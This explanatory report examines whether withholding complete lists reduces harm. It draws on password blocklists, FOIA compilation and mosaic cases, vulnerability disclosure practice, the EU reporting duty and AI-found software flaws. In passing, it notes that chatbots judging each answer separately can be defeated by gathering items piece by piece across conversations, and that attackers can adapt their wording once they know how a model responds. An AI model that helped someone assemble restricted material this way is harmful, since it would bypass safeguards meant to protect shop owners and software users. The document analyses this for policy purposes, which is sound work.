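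Defenders also keep lists of common passwords, and refuse to let users choose anything on them. Unlike in the 50-method model, completing the list adds little for the defender, because a site can limit the number of login attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend a blocklist long enough to cover what attackers are likely to guess before they reach that limit, and say that "excessively large" blocklists add little security. NIST's appendix adds that such lists are likely to frustrate people trying to choose a memorable password.

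Attackers gain a great deal from guessing passwords in a good order. Blocki and Liu examined passwords from the web host 000webhost and allowed about 8.4 million guesses per account. The best cracking software they considered would open at most 14% of accounts, while an attacker who knew exactly how popular each password was would open at least 39%.

AI could narrow that gap, although a general chatbot may not be the best tool. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested general language models on password guessing and found that their guesses often made sense as language but weren't targeted well enough. *PassGPT+* (2026) combines the knowledge in a pretrained language model with training on passwords, and does significantly better than an earlier model trained only on leaked passwords.

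A list doesn't have to fit its target closely to be useful, either. Bonneau compared the 1,000 most common passwords of users with different preferred languages. Compared with a list made for the target group, the worst-matched list reduced an attacker's success by a factor of 4.8, while the global list never reduced it by more than a factor of 2.2. Passwords may be unusual, but this suggests that a generic list of common items can be useful against many targets, including ones its compiler never considered.

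### What a request for "all" suggests about the asker

Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that breaking into a network is a goal for attackers and a common test for defenders, while rewriting code to remove flaws is not an offensive act. By the same reasoning, a request to help close each gap in a refund policy is better evidence of a defensive purpose than a request to find the gaps, though the word "all" in a request is harder to interpret.

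By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sender who asks for everything is malicious equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how often malicious senders ask for everything to how often other senders do.

Suppose 5% of the people who ask about shoplifting methods plan to steal. If 20% of these thieves and 40% of everyone else ask for every method, the share of thieves among those who ask for every method is (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4), or 2.6%, so a request for the full list makes an innocent purpose more likely. If instead 40% of thieves and 20% of everyone else ask for every method, the share rises to 9.5%. Thieves would have to be more than 19 times as likely as other people to ask for a full list to make up most of those who ask for one.

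Even the smaller changes could affect the decision. If the harm from one thief is 20 times the benefit to one honest asker, then under the rule from the start of this report, a model should answer when fewer than about 4.8% of senders are malicious. It would answer at 2.6% and decline at 5% or 9.5%.

The 50-method model gives some reason to expect the first result, since owners need the whole list and thieves can usually manage with part of it. But the argument is weakened because many honest askers aren't defenders. A novelist or a curious customer may be satisfied with a few examples, which lowers the share of honest people who ask for the whole list. A thief who has already failed with the common methods also has good reason to want the rest.

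A request for only the rare methods, or for those that staff tend to miss, is therefore more worrying than a request for all of them. It still isn't strong evidence of bad intent, because an owner who has already dealt with the common methods would ask for the same thing. Wording also becomes less informative once people know how a model responds to it, since thieves would start asking for everything if that made a model more likely to help.

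All the rates in this example are invented. The studies of passwords and software flaws can't supply real ones, because they measured how attacks work rather than who asks for lists. Estimating the rates would require a sample of requests and an independent way to learn what each sender meant to do, since the chatbot's own records would contain only the wording and any unverified reason the sender gave.

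## Does withholding a list help if its items can be gathered one by one?

A model that declines to write a complete list may still answer questions about each item, so a patient person can assemble the list from the answers. US agencies have the same difficulty with their records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency must release any document a person requests unless an exemption applies. Courts have therefore had to decide whether an agency can withhold a collection when it would release any single part.

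### The rule on compilations

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying national security information. It allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions.

One condition is that the relationship must itself meet the ordinary standards for classification, so a list can't be classified just because it is long. The relationship has to concern a subject listed in the order, such as military plans or the weaknesses of an installation. An official must also reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave the information unclassified.

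The other condition is that no single item already reveals the relationship. If one does, classifying the full set is pointless while that item remains available.

Gaps in a refund policy that can be exploited only in combination could meet this condition, but a list of slur spellings usually would not. Unlike the regulation on nuclear secrets, the order doesn't mention completeness, so a list that adds just the knowledge that it is complete would qualify only on a generous reading of "relationship".

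The order was still in force when Allard and Robinson taught it at a FOIA workshop in 2019 (*The FOIA and Classified National Security Information*). They list eight presidential orders on classification since 1951, so the rules change fairly often.

Allard and Robinson separate two arguments for secrecy that people often confuse. The compilation theory applies when an agency has put unclassified facts into one record, such as a dated list of every intelligence study from a certain period. The mosaic theory applies when a knowledgeable reader could work out a secret from many separate records, such as all those on arms sales to a friendly country over several years. A model that refuses to write one long list is relying on the compilation theory, but it would also need the mosaic theory to justify stopping someone from collecting the same items in separate conversations.

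### Asking for one rating at a time

In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, decided on appeal in 1982, a newspaper reporter had used FOIA to request the Army's ratings of its 168 major combat units in four resource areas, or 672 numbers. According to Quist's chapter, *Classification of Compilations of Information*, an Army regulation stated unequivocally that a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The Army still refused the request, saying that the regulation referred only to raw data and that the full set was more sensitive than its parts.

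The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It reasoned that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings, which would avoid the compilation problem. The court was not convinced by the Army's affidavit, which said that such an attempt "would have been uncovered at a very early stage" and that the Army would not have provided the individual ratings.

The appeals court sided with the Army. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982) reports that the judges cited the affidavit and an earlier case in which they had rejected an argument similar to the reporter's. They also held that an agency's affidavits on classification deserve "the utmost deference". Three generals had sworn that the Army always treated this information as classified. Quist suspects that a change in the Army's regulation may also have influenced the court. Immediately after first refusing the reporter,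 the Army had changed the regulation to classify the ratings of single units as Confidential.

The Army won, but its conduct rather undermines the idea that a set can be secret while its items are available. If it would have refused single ratings once it noticed someone collecting them, those ratings were available only to people who wanted a few. After the Army classified single ratings, it could refuse the next request without the compilation theory.

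Quist also objects that the compiler added nothing by stating the Army's overall combat strength, since a reader could deduce it from the ratings. The 2009 order largely avoids this dispute because it covers any relationship that the compiled items reveal and the individual items don't, whether or not the compiler added anything.

### Keeping track of past requests

The Army's claim that it would have noticed was plausible because it held all the ratings, and presumably few people ask how ready a particular Army unit is for combat. If three such requests normally arrived each year, 20 would stand out, no matter who sent them. But if a chatbot answers thousands of questions about shoplifting every day, 50 more would be unlikely to stand out.

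A database can automatically check for users who are gathering a restricted set piece by piece. It keeps a history of what each user has seen and blocks any answer that would complete the set. If the rule is a simple count, the software only has to store which records each user received.

The amount of checking grows quickly if a user could infer the secret from a combination of answers. Someone with 100 past answers has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four, and a new answer could reveal a secret when combined with any of these. Designers can avoid most of this work by listing the dangerous combinations in advance, but the software will then miss any they didn't think of. The software also has to keep the history for years, because users can keep copies of what they saw.

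Even a perfect history of a user's requests leaves out what the user learned elsewhere. The Department of Justice describes another case from 1982, in which a court let the Navy withhold the total amounts of prescription drugs dispensed to the office of Congress's physician. The records named no patients, but the court reasoned that a drug's name could be "the missing link" for somebody who already knew a little about a member's health.

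Collusion is an even harder problem. As described earlier, some Army systems treated any set of more than five records as secret. Suppose the Army had applied that limit to the 168 units in *Taylor*.

| Whose requests count toward the limit of five | People needed to collect all 168 units | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (no limit) | 1 | None |
| Each person's separately | 34 | Cannot see a sixth unit |
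| Everyone's together | No number is enough | Gets no new unit once others have seen five |

A separate limit for each person fails if 34 people share what they receive. A single limit for everyone stops them, but five idle requests from strangers can use up the whole public's allowance. The Army could try applying a shared limit only to suspected groups, but it would have to know who is working with whom, and it might mistake colleagues in one office for conspirators.

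Refusals can also reveal information. If a database refuses only the answers that would complete a secret, the user learns from each refusal which missing piece matters.

Researchers have shown that AI systems that judge each answer separately have the same limitation, and that guarding against it makes them less useful to ordinary people. A long record of what everyone asked also has its own aggregation risk, since anyone who stole it would learn far more about a person than any one question reveals.

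### Practical obscurity

A collection may be worth withholding even when nobody monitors who gathers its items, because gathering them is tedious. This reasoning was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989).

The FBI kept criminal records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee asked for the parts of Charles Medico's rap sheet that were matters of public record. A state commission had said that organized crime figures dominated his family's company, which had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. The requesters argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a summary of his arrests and convictions, because these are public events and usually appear in court records.

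The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. Scattered records provide what the government called "practical obscurity", meaning that the facts are public but few people will do the work of finding them all.

The Court thought the government's spending on compiling and indexing the rap sheets showed that the facts in them were not freely available. If they had been, nobody would have needed FOIA to get them. The Court also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events were on public record. It read federal law as recognizing that a compilation's effect on privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information" in it.

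The Court stated the risk of aggregation clearly, but its decision also depended on the public benefit of disclosure. FOIA is meant to show the public what the government is doing, and the Court thought that a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little or nothing about that. A shop owner who wants a list of shoplifting methods has a stronger claim to it.

Practical obscurity protects well against people who are only mildly interested, such as a nosy neighbor or a prospective employer, but not against the foreign intelligence services Quist had in mind.

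### The effort test

Quist considered a national security rule that would have given similar weight to the work of collecting information. Under this effort test, officials would classify a compilation if it took substantial effort to produce and an adversary would need about as much effort to get the same information. Having to do that work would leave the adversary with fewer resources for doing harm.

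To define "substantial", Quist points to a figure from an earlier chapter of the same book, *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*. In 1945, the leaders of the Manhattan Project set principles for what to include in the Smyth Report, a public account of the work on the atomic bomb. Under one of them, they could publish anything that 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Information that an adversary could get with less than 15 person-years of work was thus not worth classifying. According to the chapter, this is the only known numerical guidance on the question.

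Quist rejects the effort test for compilations because the Manhattan Project's guideline was for measurements that require scientific expertise, whereas a clerk can make a mere compilation. Quist adds that effort is not a factor in trade secret law when someone merely rearranges public information, and that most US appeals courts take the same view of copyright in compilations. These objections seem weak if the aim is to slow an adversary down, since clerical work can take as long as laboratory work.

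Few of the lists in this report would pass the test anyway. At 2,000 working hours a year, 15 person-years is 30,000 hours. The shop owner in the earlier example needed about 225 hours to find all 50 shoplifting methods, which is less than 1% of that.

Software lowers an adversary's effort much further. Suppose a list draws on 30,000 public documents, and a person needs an hour to find and read each one. Making the list by hand takes the full 15 person-years. A program that processes one document per second finishes in a little over eight hours, so the list no longer passes the test, however much work went into the original.

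The test is still somewhat useful where software can't reach the items. Somebody may have to fetch paper files from an archive, pay a fee for each record or visit a shop to see whether a method would work there. Practical obscurity has the same limits. It protected people like Medico because their records were in many buildings, and it largely disappears once a single search covers them all.

In the example of the 30,000 documents, a model's refusal adds 15 person-years of work for the asker if no other program will do the job, but about eight hours if one will.

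Delay can still be valuable. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* notes that the time an adversary needs sometimes matters more than the effort, because a delay in acquiring a weapon may decide a battle or a war. Similarly, delaying a thief by a week helps a shop owner who uses the week to close some gaps. The chapter also explains that the United States kept some uranium enrichment techniques secret, although the Soviet Union had long since mastered the technology, because less advanced countries had not. A list that would be useless to an expert thief might likewise help a beginner.

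However, the extra effort filters out less persistent people, whatever their intentions. If nine in ten thieves and nine in ten shop owners give up when a model refuses, the refusal prevents the same share of the harm and of the benefit. If the list would have done more good than harm, the refusal is still a mistake. Withholding works better when honest people can easily get the list another way, for example through a trade association that checks its members.

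### The mosaic theory and its critics

Officials who can't stop people from gathering harmless items may decide to withhold the items themselves. Judge Robb gave an influential defense of doing so in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978).

The plaintiffs were 27 people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War. They alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international communications without warrants. The NSA's watchlists had included about 1,200 Americans at one time or another. The court had to decide whether the agency had to reveal whether it had acquired the plaintiffs' messages.

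Robb rejected as naive the plaintiffs' argument that a simple yes or no would reveal nothing about the NSA's methods. A foreign government that had communicated with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had not, and learn which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic", in which analysts fit together thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. The court allowed the NSA to stay silent, so the plaintiffs could not establish a fact vital to their case.

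The circuits example is fairly convincing because it identifies the pieces, the government that would combine them, and the secret that government would learn. Critics have focused on the fact that agencies can also invoke the theory without giving any of these details.

David Pozen traced the history of the mosaic theory in a 2005 note for the *Yale Law Journal* (abstract reprinted in Resource Connection, 2005). Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies used it more aggressively after September 11, 2001, and applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable", open to abuse and in tension with FOIA. Pozen argues, against precedent, that judges should examine such claims more closely. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also considers the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but observes that people usually offer it as an argument.

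A mosaic claim can become unfalsifiable. An agency might tell a judge that one dull document would complete a picture for an adversary who already holds the other pieces. If the judge asks which pieces, the agency can reply that naming them would reveal the picture. Evidence that the document is harmless by itself can't refute the claim, because the agency has already conceded that point.

In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) studied FOIA cases in which the government claimed that information was classified. Courts upheld the claims despite substandard submissions 76.2% of the time, and the quality of a submission had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The figures cover classified information in general, so they don't show how courts treat mosaic claims in particular, but they suggest that the deference in *Taylor* was not unusual.

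Tests could provide better evidence. Judge Williams mentions one in an opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019). The FBI called it "Operation Mosaic", and its director, William Webster, described it in a 1982 article. The lawsuit was over the FBI's records of its own thinking about mosaic theory, and the court ruled that the FBI had not sufficiently explained how it decided which files were relevant to the request.

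An AI developer could make an equally untestable claim by having a model refuse a harmless question because the answer might be one piece of something worse. The 2009 order suggests a reasonable standard for such refusals. The developer should be able to describe the damage and say what the combined answers would reveal that the single answer doesn't.

### What is already public

In another FOIA case, the judges wanted to know how much of a withheld collection was already in public libraries. The Department of Defense issued a bulletin every two weeks that listed research reports with restricted circulation. It included only entries that were themselves unclassified. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization, requested the bulletins, and the department refused.

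In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the department argued that someone who read all the entries could infer where US weapons research was heading. Even a project's disappearance from the list would be a clue, since the work must have either ended or become too secret to list. The Committee answered that readers couldn't tell which. Judge Becker replied that a hostile country would still know where to concentrate its spying.

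Becker compared the bulletins to a jigsaw puzzle whose picture people can guess before it is finished. In principle, a court could order the release of as many entries as possible without letting people guess the picture. Becker was "most reluctant" to decide how many that was and deferred to the department's expertise.

The opinion also considers removing only the sensitive part of a list. The department can delete the dates if the danger lies in the order in which scientists wrote the reports, or the summaries if the danger lies there. Quist describes a 1978 case in which a court let the National Security Council withhold a dated list of its studies but did not rule out a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

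Although Becker accepted the compilation theory, the court sent the case back because the experts disagreed about the facts. The department's witness reported that 9,083 of 12,334 entries in a computer file for 1983, or 74%, included a summary. The Committee's witness had read four of that year's 26 bulletins and found very few summaries. The Committee's witness also said that a significant number of the entries appeared in much the same form in a catalog available at public libraries. Becker thought there might be no problem in releasing those entries if their form and arrangement were identical to the catalog's. Judge Garth dissented, arguing that the number of summaries was irrelevant once the court had accepted that the titles alone might reveal something sensitive.

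The lower court never published an answer about the catalog. When it took up the case again, the department had already replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The Committee asked for the old bulletins with the same information removed. According to Quist, the court refused and had filed no written opinion when Quist wrote.

In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues examined whether public geographic data would help terrorists attack critical sites in the United States. They selected the 629 federal datasets that seemed most likely to contain information about such sites. RAND, which ran the study, reports in its summary, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, that fewer than 6% of them (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker, and that less than 1% (at most six) looked useful and seemed to have no equivalent elsewhere.

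The magazine EOM also gives the 6% figure and adds that the researchers found no dataset essential to an attacker. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) says the researchers identified more than 300 non-federal sources of similar information, including companies, universities and foreign organizations. The few datasets that were both useful and unique are no longer online, according to Nextgov's *Rand* (2004).

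A rule against publishing anything useful to an attacker could therefore have removed up to 37 datasets, but only about six of those removals would have denied an attacker information. The researchers deliberately chose datasets that looked sensitive, so the share of all federal map data that is both useful to an attacker and unavailable elsewhere is probably smaller than in their sample.

However, the percentages count each dataset separately, so they don't rule out that several datasets that are unhelpful on their own could be useful together. More map data has gone online since 2004, which probably leaves fewer datasets unique, but software has also made them easier to combine.

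## What has computer security learned from publishing catalogues of weaknesses?

Programmers can fix a flaw in software, but nobody can move a dam that appears on a public map. A dangerous list of software flaws may therefore become nearly harmless within a few months. This means people in computer security can publish the whole list a little later, an option that judges and classification officers rarely have.

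Most people who find security flaws now practice some form of coordinated disclosure. The finder privately reports the technical details to the product's maker and gives a date when they will become public. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and releases it to users. The finder then publishes the details, usually at the deadline even if the maker has fixed nothing.

The practice grew out of a long dispute. From 1993, subscribers to the mailing list Bugtraq published flaws in full, often without waiting for the maker. Advocates of this full disclosure argued that companies ignored private reports, and that users who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the faulty feature. They also argued that criminals already knew about the flaws. Locksmiths had made the same argument in the 1850s, when a treatise on locks edited by Charles Tomlinson stated that rogues "know already much more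 than we can teach them".

Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, disagreed in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He argued that the people who wrote recent computer worms had relied on techniques researchers had published.

Publicity seems to make companies fix flaws sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, the company was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A publication deadline applies the same pressure but gives the company a head start on attackers.

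### How long to wait

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has been shortening that head start. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced new deadlines on November 13. The table shows how many days Project Zero waits after privately reporting a flaw before it publishes the details.

| When the maker releases a patch | Rule until November 2026 | Current rule | From February 2, 2027 | From January 3, 2028 |
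|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a patch before the details came out. Silvanovich argues that this delay no longer protects them, because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. These models also make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw independently while the maker is still working on a patch.

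The new rule is more lenient in some cases. A maker that releases a patch on day 20 now gets 70 more days before publication instead of 30. Project Zero adopted the rule partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate with the maker over whether each one counts as fixed.

Makers that don't fix flaws faster than before will leave their users exposed. Project Zero's figures show that makers took 52 days on average in 2021 to fix the flaws it reported. A maker that takes 80 days will leave users with a published flaw and no patch for 20 days under the 2027 rule, and for 50 days under the 2028 rule. Silvanovich says the change is gradual because makers warned that a sudden one would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Some companies might also give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

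If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the wait before publication to seven days. The team can wait longer if publication would cause harm on a huge scale, but it has done so only five times in 12 years.

Since 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. One purpose is to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products. Willis (2025) calls the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That is probably right for most entries. In early November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page showed new reports about Apple's image-handling software, where any capable attacker would look anyway. A similar entry for an obscure product could give attackers a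 useful hint.

### Public catalogs and private stocks

Once a flaw is public, it usually gets an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalog that anyone can read. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation started CVE in 1999 and has run it with US government money, while hundreds of companies and other organizations contribute entries. Each entry has a number, a short description and some links. Before CVE numbers existed, two security products might have used different names for the same flaw, and a customer couldn't tell whether the products had found one problem or two.

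Since 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has maintained a much shorter public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and defenders have a clear remedy, such as a patch. Defenders can use these entries to decide what to fix first, and attackers learn little from them.

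Defenders seem to fix flaws on the list sooner. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), the security ratings company Bitsight found that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on the list, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The list may not explain the whole difference, since a flaw that attackers are using is likely to get attention anyway.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalog describes attackers' behavior rather than flaws in particular products. It covers more than 200 techniques for attacking an organization's computers, such as ways of stealing passwords, with real examples and advice on detection and prevention. According to *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the techniques come mostly from public reports of real attacks, so at least some attackers already know them. Patches can't eliminate most of these techniques, including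 password theft, so a rule against publishing before a fix would keep most of ATT&CK secret forever.

Stocks of unfixed flaws are private. Software companies keep them in their bug-tracking databases, researchers hold them until a deadline passes, and intelligence agencies keep some for spying. Each holder tries to limit access to its own staff and a few people it trusts.

### Do attacks rise after publication?

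The largest measured increase in attacks after flaws became public comes from *Before We Knew It* (2012). Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws, then checked whether those files had been circulating before the flaws were made public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret, for 312 days on average. Once these flaws were public, the number of attacks using them rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

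Some of that increase would probably have happened without any published details. Attackers use a secret flaw sparingly because heavy use would expose it, and they lose that reason for restraint once the flaw is known. They can also learn about the flaw by studying the patch, which often comes out at about the same time as the details. The study also counted attacks whether or not they succeeded, and attacks on patched computers fail.

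Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to separate the effects of patches and publication in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, using decoy computers that recorded attacks. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined after a maker patched a secret flaw, but fell at first after a maker patched one that was already public. This suggests that a patch alone can reveal a secret flaw to attackers. Silvanovich now says language models work out flaws from patches within hours or less.

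Most flaws published in the CVE catalog don't seem to attract attackers. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) compared 192,035 published flaws with records of attacks from July 2016 to December 2022 and found attempts to exploit 12,243 of them, or 6.4%. The true share is higher because sensors miss some attacks.

More detailed information is riskier. The same research group maintains the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw. They fitted the first version to 25,159 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 3.7% within a year of publication. In that model, published code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw multiplied the odds of an attack by about 4.5, and code built into a ready-made attack tool multiplied them by about 7.4. A flaw with a 2% chance of attack would have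 about an 8% chance once demonstration code was public. These are correlations, and researchers may prefer to write code for flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway.

Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, has tracked the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. It excludes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, so it understates how often defenders are too late.

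In *State of Exploitation 2026*, the security company VulnCheck reports 884 flaws for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in 2025. For about 29% of them, that evidence dated from on or before the day of the CVE entry, up from about 24% in 2024. Delaying those entries could not have kept the flaws from the first attackers, but it might have kept them from many later ones.

Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that attacks increase once a flaw is public, but weaker evidence about how much of the increase is due to the written details. They support CVE's practice of briefly listing many flaws more than they support publishing working attack code.

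### Why a stock of unfixed flaws is so dangerous

Even one serious unfixed flaw can allow great damage, but a stock of them also carries aggregation risk. Attackers often need several flaws at once, such as one to take over a web browser and another to get from the browser into the rest of the computer. Someone who steals a large stock can look for such combinations.

Suppose 100 unfixed flaws are each stored in a different place, and the same attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaking into each place this year. The attacker will steal two flaws on average. If all 100 are in one database with a 2% chance of a break-in, the average is still two. But 100 flaws form 4,950 pairs. With separate storage, the attacker gets both flaws in a given pair with probability 0.02 × 0.02, so the average number of pairs stolen is about 2. With a single database, it is 4,950 × 0.02, or 99.

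Only a few of those pairs would be useful together, but storing the flaws in one place makes the attacker 50 times as likely to get each useful pair. A large database is also a more attractive target, so its chance of a break-in is probably above 2%.

Software makers can't avoid this risk entirely, since their staff need a list of bugs to fix them. In October 2017, Reuters reported that a skilled hacking group had broken into Microsoft's secret bug database in 2013. Five former employees described the theft, which the company had never made public. The database included serious unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and the former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed them within months.

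Microsoft later looked for signs that the thieves had used the stolen database. It found that attackers had exploited some of the flaws listed there, but concluded that the attackers could have learned about those flaws elsewhere. Three of the former employees told Reuters that the study had too little data to be conclusive. Even a company with unusually good access to evidence could not establish afterwards how much risk the stolen list had added.

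A theft from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, left clearer evidence. Mozilla announced in 2015 that an intruder had read 185 private bug reports through a trusted user's account. Of these, 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those flaws when the intruder read the reports, but the intruder apparently used one that was still open to attack Firefox users.

A thief gains less from a stock of flaws if other people have already found many of them. Two studies from 2017 give different estimates of how quickly others find them. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs or methods for using a flaw) and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used reports to software makers and estimated 15–20%. Even at the higher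 rate, at least 80% of the flaws in a newly stolen stock would be unknown to everyone else a year later.

AI could make people more likely to find the same flaw independently. If 20% of flaws are found independently each year at a steady rate, about 5% are found within 90 days. If searching became ten times as fast, 42% would be found within 90 days and 17% within 30. This is the reasoning behind Project Zero's shorter deadlines, but nobody has measured the new rate well enough to say that 30 days is the right deadline.

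### The dispute over Europe's reporting duty

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to tell the authorities about certain flaws before they have fixed them. The draft required software makers to report a flaw to government agencies within 24 hours if attackers were exploiting it. Digital rights groups objected in June 2023 in an open letter, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less*. In October, 56 experts from organizations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro signed a second open letter, according to EFF, a US digital rights group that also signed it.

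In their letter, published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), the experts warned that dozens of agencies would share "a real-time database of software with unmitigated vulnerabilities". Spies or criminals might break into it, and governments might use the flaws for surveillance. The experts also argued that the agencies could do little with it to protect the public, since normally only the software's maker can write a patch.

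They acknowledged that the reports would not contain a full technical analysis, but argued that a skilled person who knows a flaw exists can reconstruct it. Willis, in arguing for early announcements, assumes that knowing a flaw exists is not enough to reconstruct it. Both could be right about different reports, because naming a large product reveals much less than describing how an attack on it works.

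The experts preferred to drop the reporting duty. If it stayed, they wanted a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks, an exemption for flaws exploited only in good-faith research, and a reference to the international standard on disclosure. They also wanted to replace the 24-hour deadline with a rule that makers report within 72 hours after a patch or other remedy becomes public.

Supporters of the duty emphasized coordination. One of them, quoted in Vigilance Security Magazine, said the rules would help organizations stop flaws from spreading, and noted that one in six devices runs an old patch. That problem involves fixes that users haven't installed, whereas the experts were worried about flaws with no fix. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page argues, more relevantly, that the law helps national response teams reduce the risks from flaws. For example, a team that learns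 of an attack could warn hospitals to disconnect a product until its maker releases a patch.

Legislators kept the 24-hour duty. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them on to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold.

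The experts got some of what they wanted. Brombach (2026) explains in *CRA Reporting* that the duty covers a flaw only if there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has abused it, which leaves out good-faith research. The national team can also delay passing on a report for justified security reasons. In some exceptional cases, ENISA receives only partial information until the national team releases the rest.

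Each flaw in the system is already known to at least one attacker, so the collection should be less dangerous than Microsoft's database, which also held flaws that perhaps no outsider had found. But the increases measured by Bilge and Dumitraş show that a flaw is much more dangerous when thousands of attackers know about it than when only one does. A theft from the system could therefore turn a few quiet attacks into many.

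The number of unfixed flaws in the collection depends on how quickly makers fix them. If makers report ten flaws a week and take four weeks to fix each one, the authorities hold details of about 40 unfixed flaws at any time. If makers take two weeks, the number falls to 20. Deleting the technical details after a fix, or storing them separately, would reduce what a thief could learn about older products, but only faster repairs would shrink the dangerous part of the collection, the details of unfixed flaws.

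The reporting system opened on September 11, 2026, the day the duty took effect. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes a fairly basic first version. Companies have to type each report into a web form in English, because they can't yet connect their own software to the system. The system will accept voluntary reports, including those of near misses, later. The security company AISLE (2026) says that its AI reviewed the system's code for flaws before the first reporting deadline and will keep checking it. These checks address part of the experts' concern about theft, but not their concern about what governments do with the reports.

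### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Coordinated disclosure works best if makers can fix flaws about as fast as researchers report them. Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project had twelve main partners and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month, then expanded to about 150 more organizations.

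Anthropic also searches for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) contained the first public figures from that search in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
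| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down to give them time to design patches.

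People also limit how quickly flaws can be reported. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security companies had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws. Earlier, about five months into the project, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Reviewers had not looked at most of the findings, so that share doesn't measure how many real flaws are waiting, but it shows that a company trying to improve security has also built up a very large stock of unfixed flaws.

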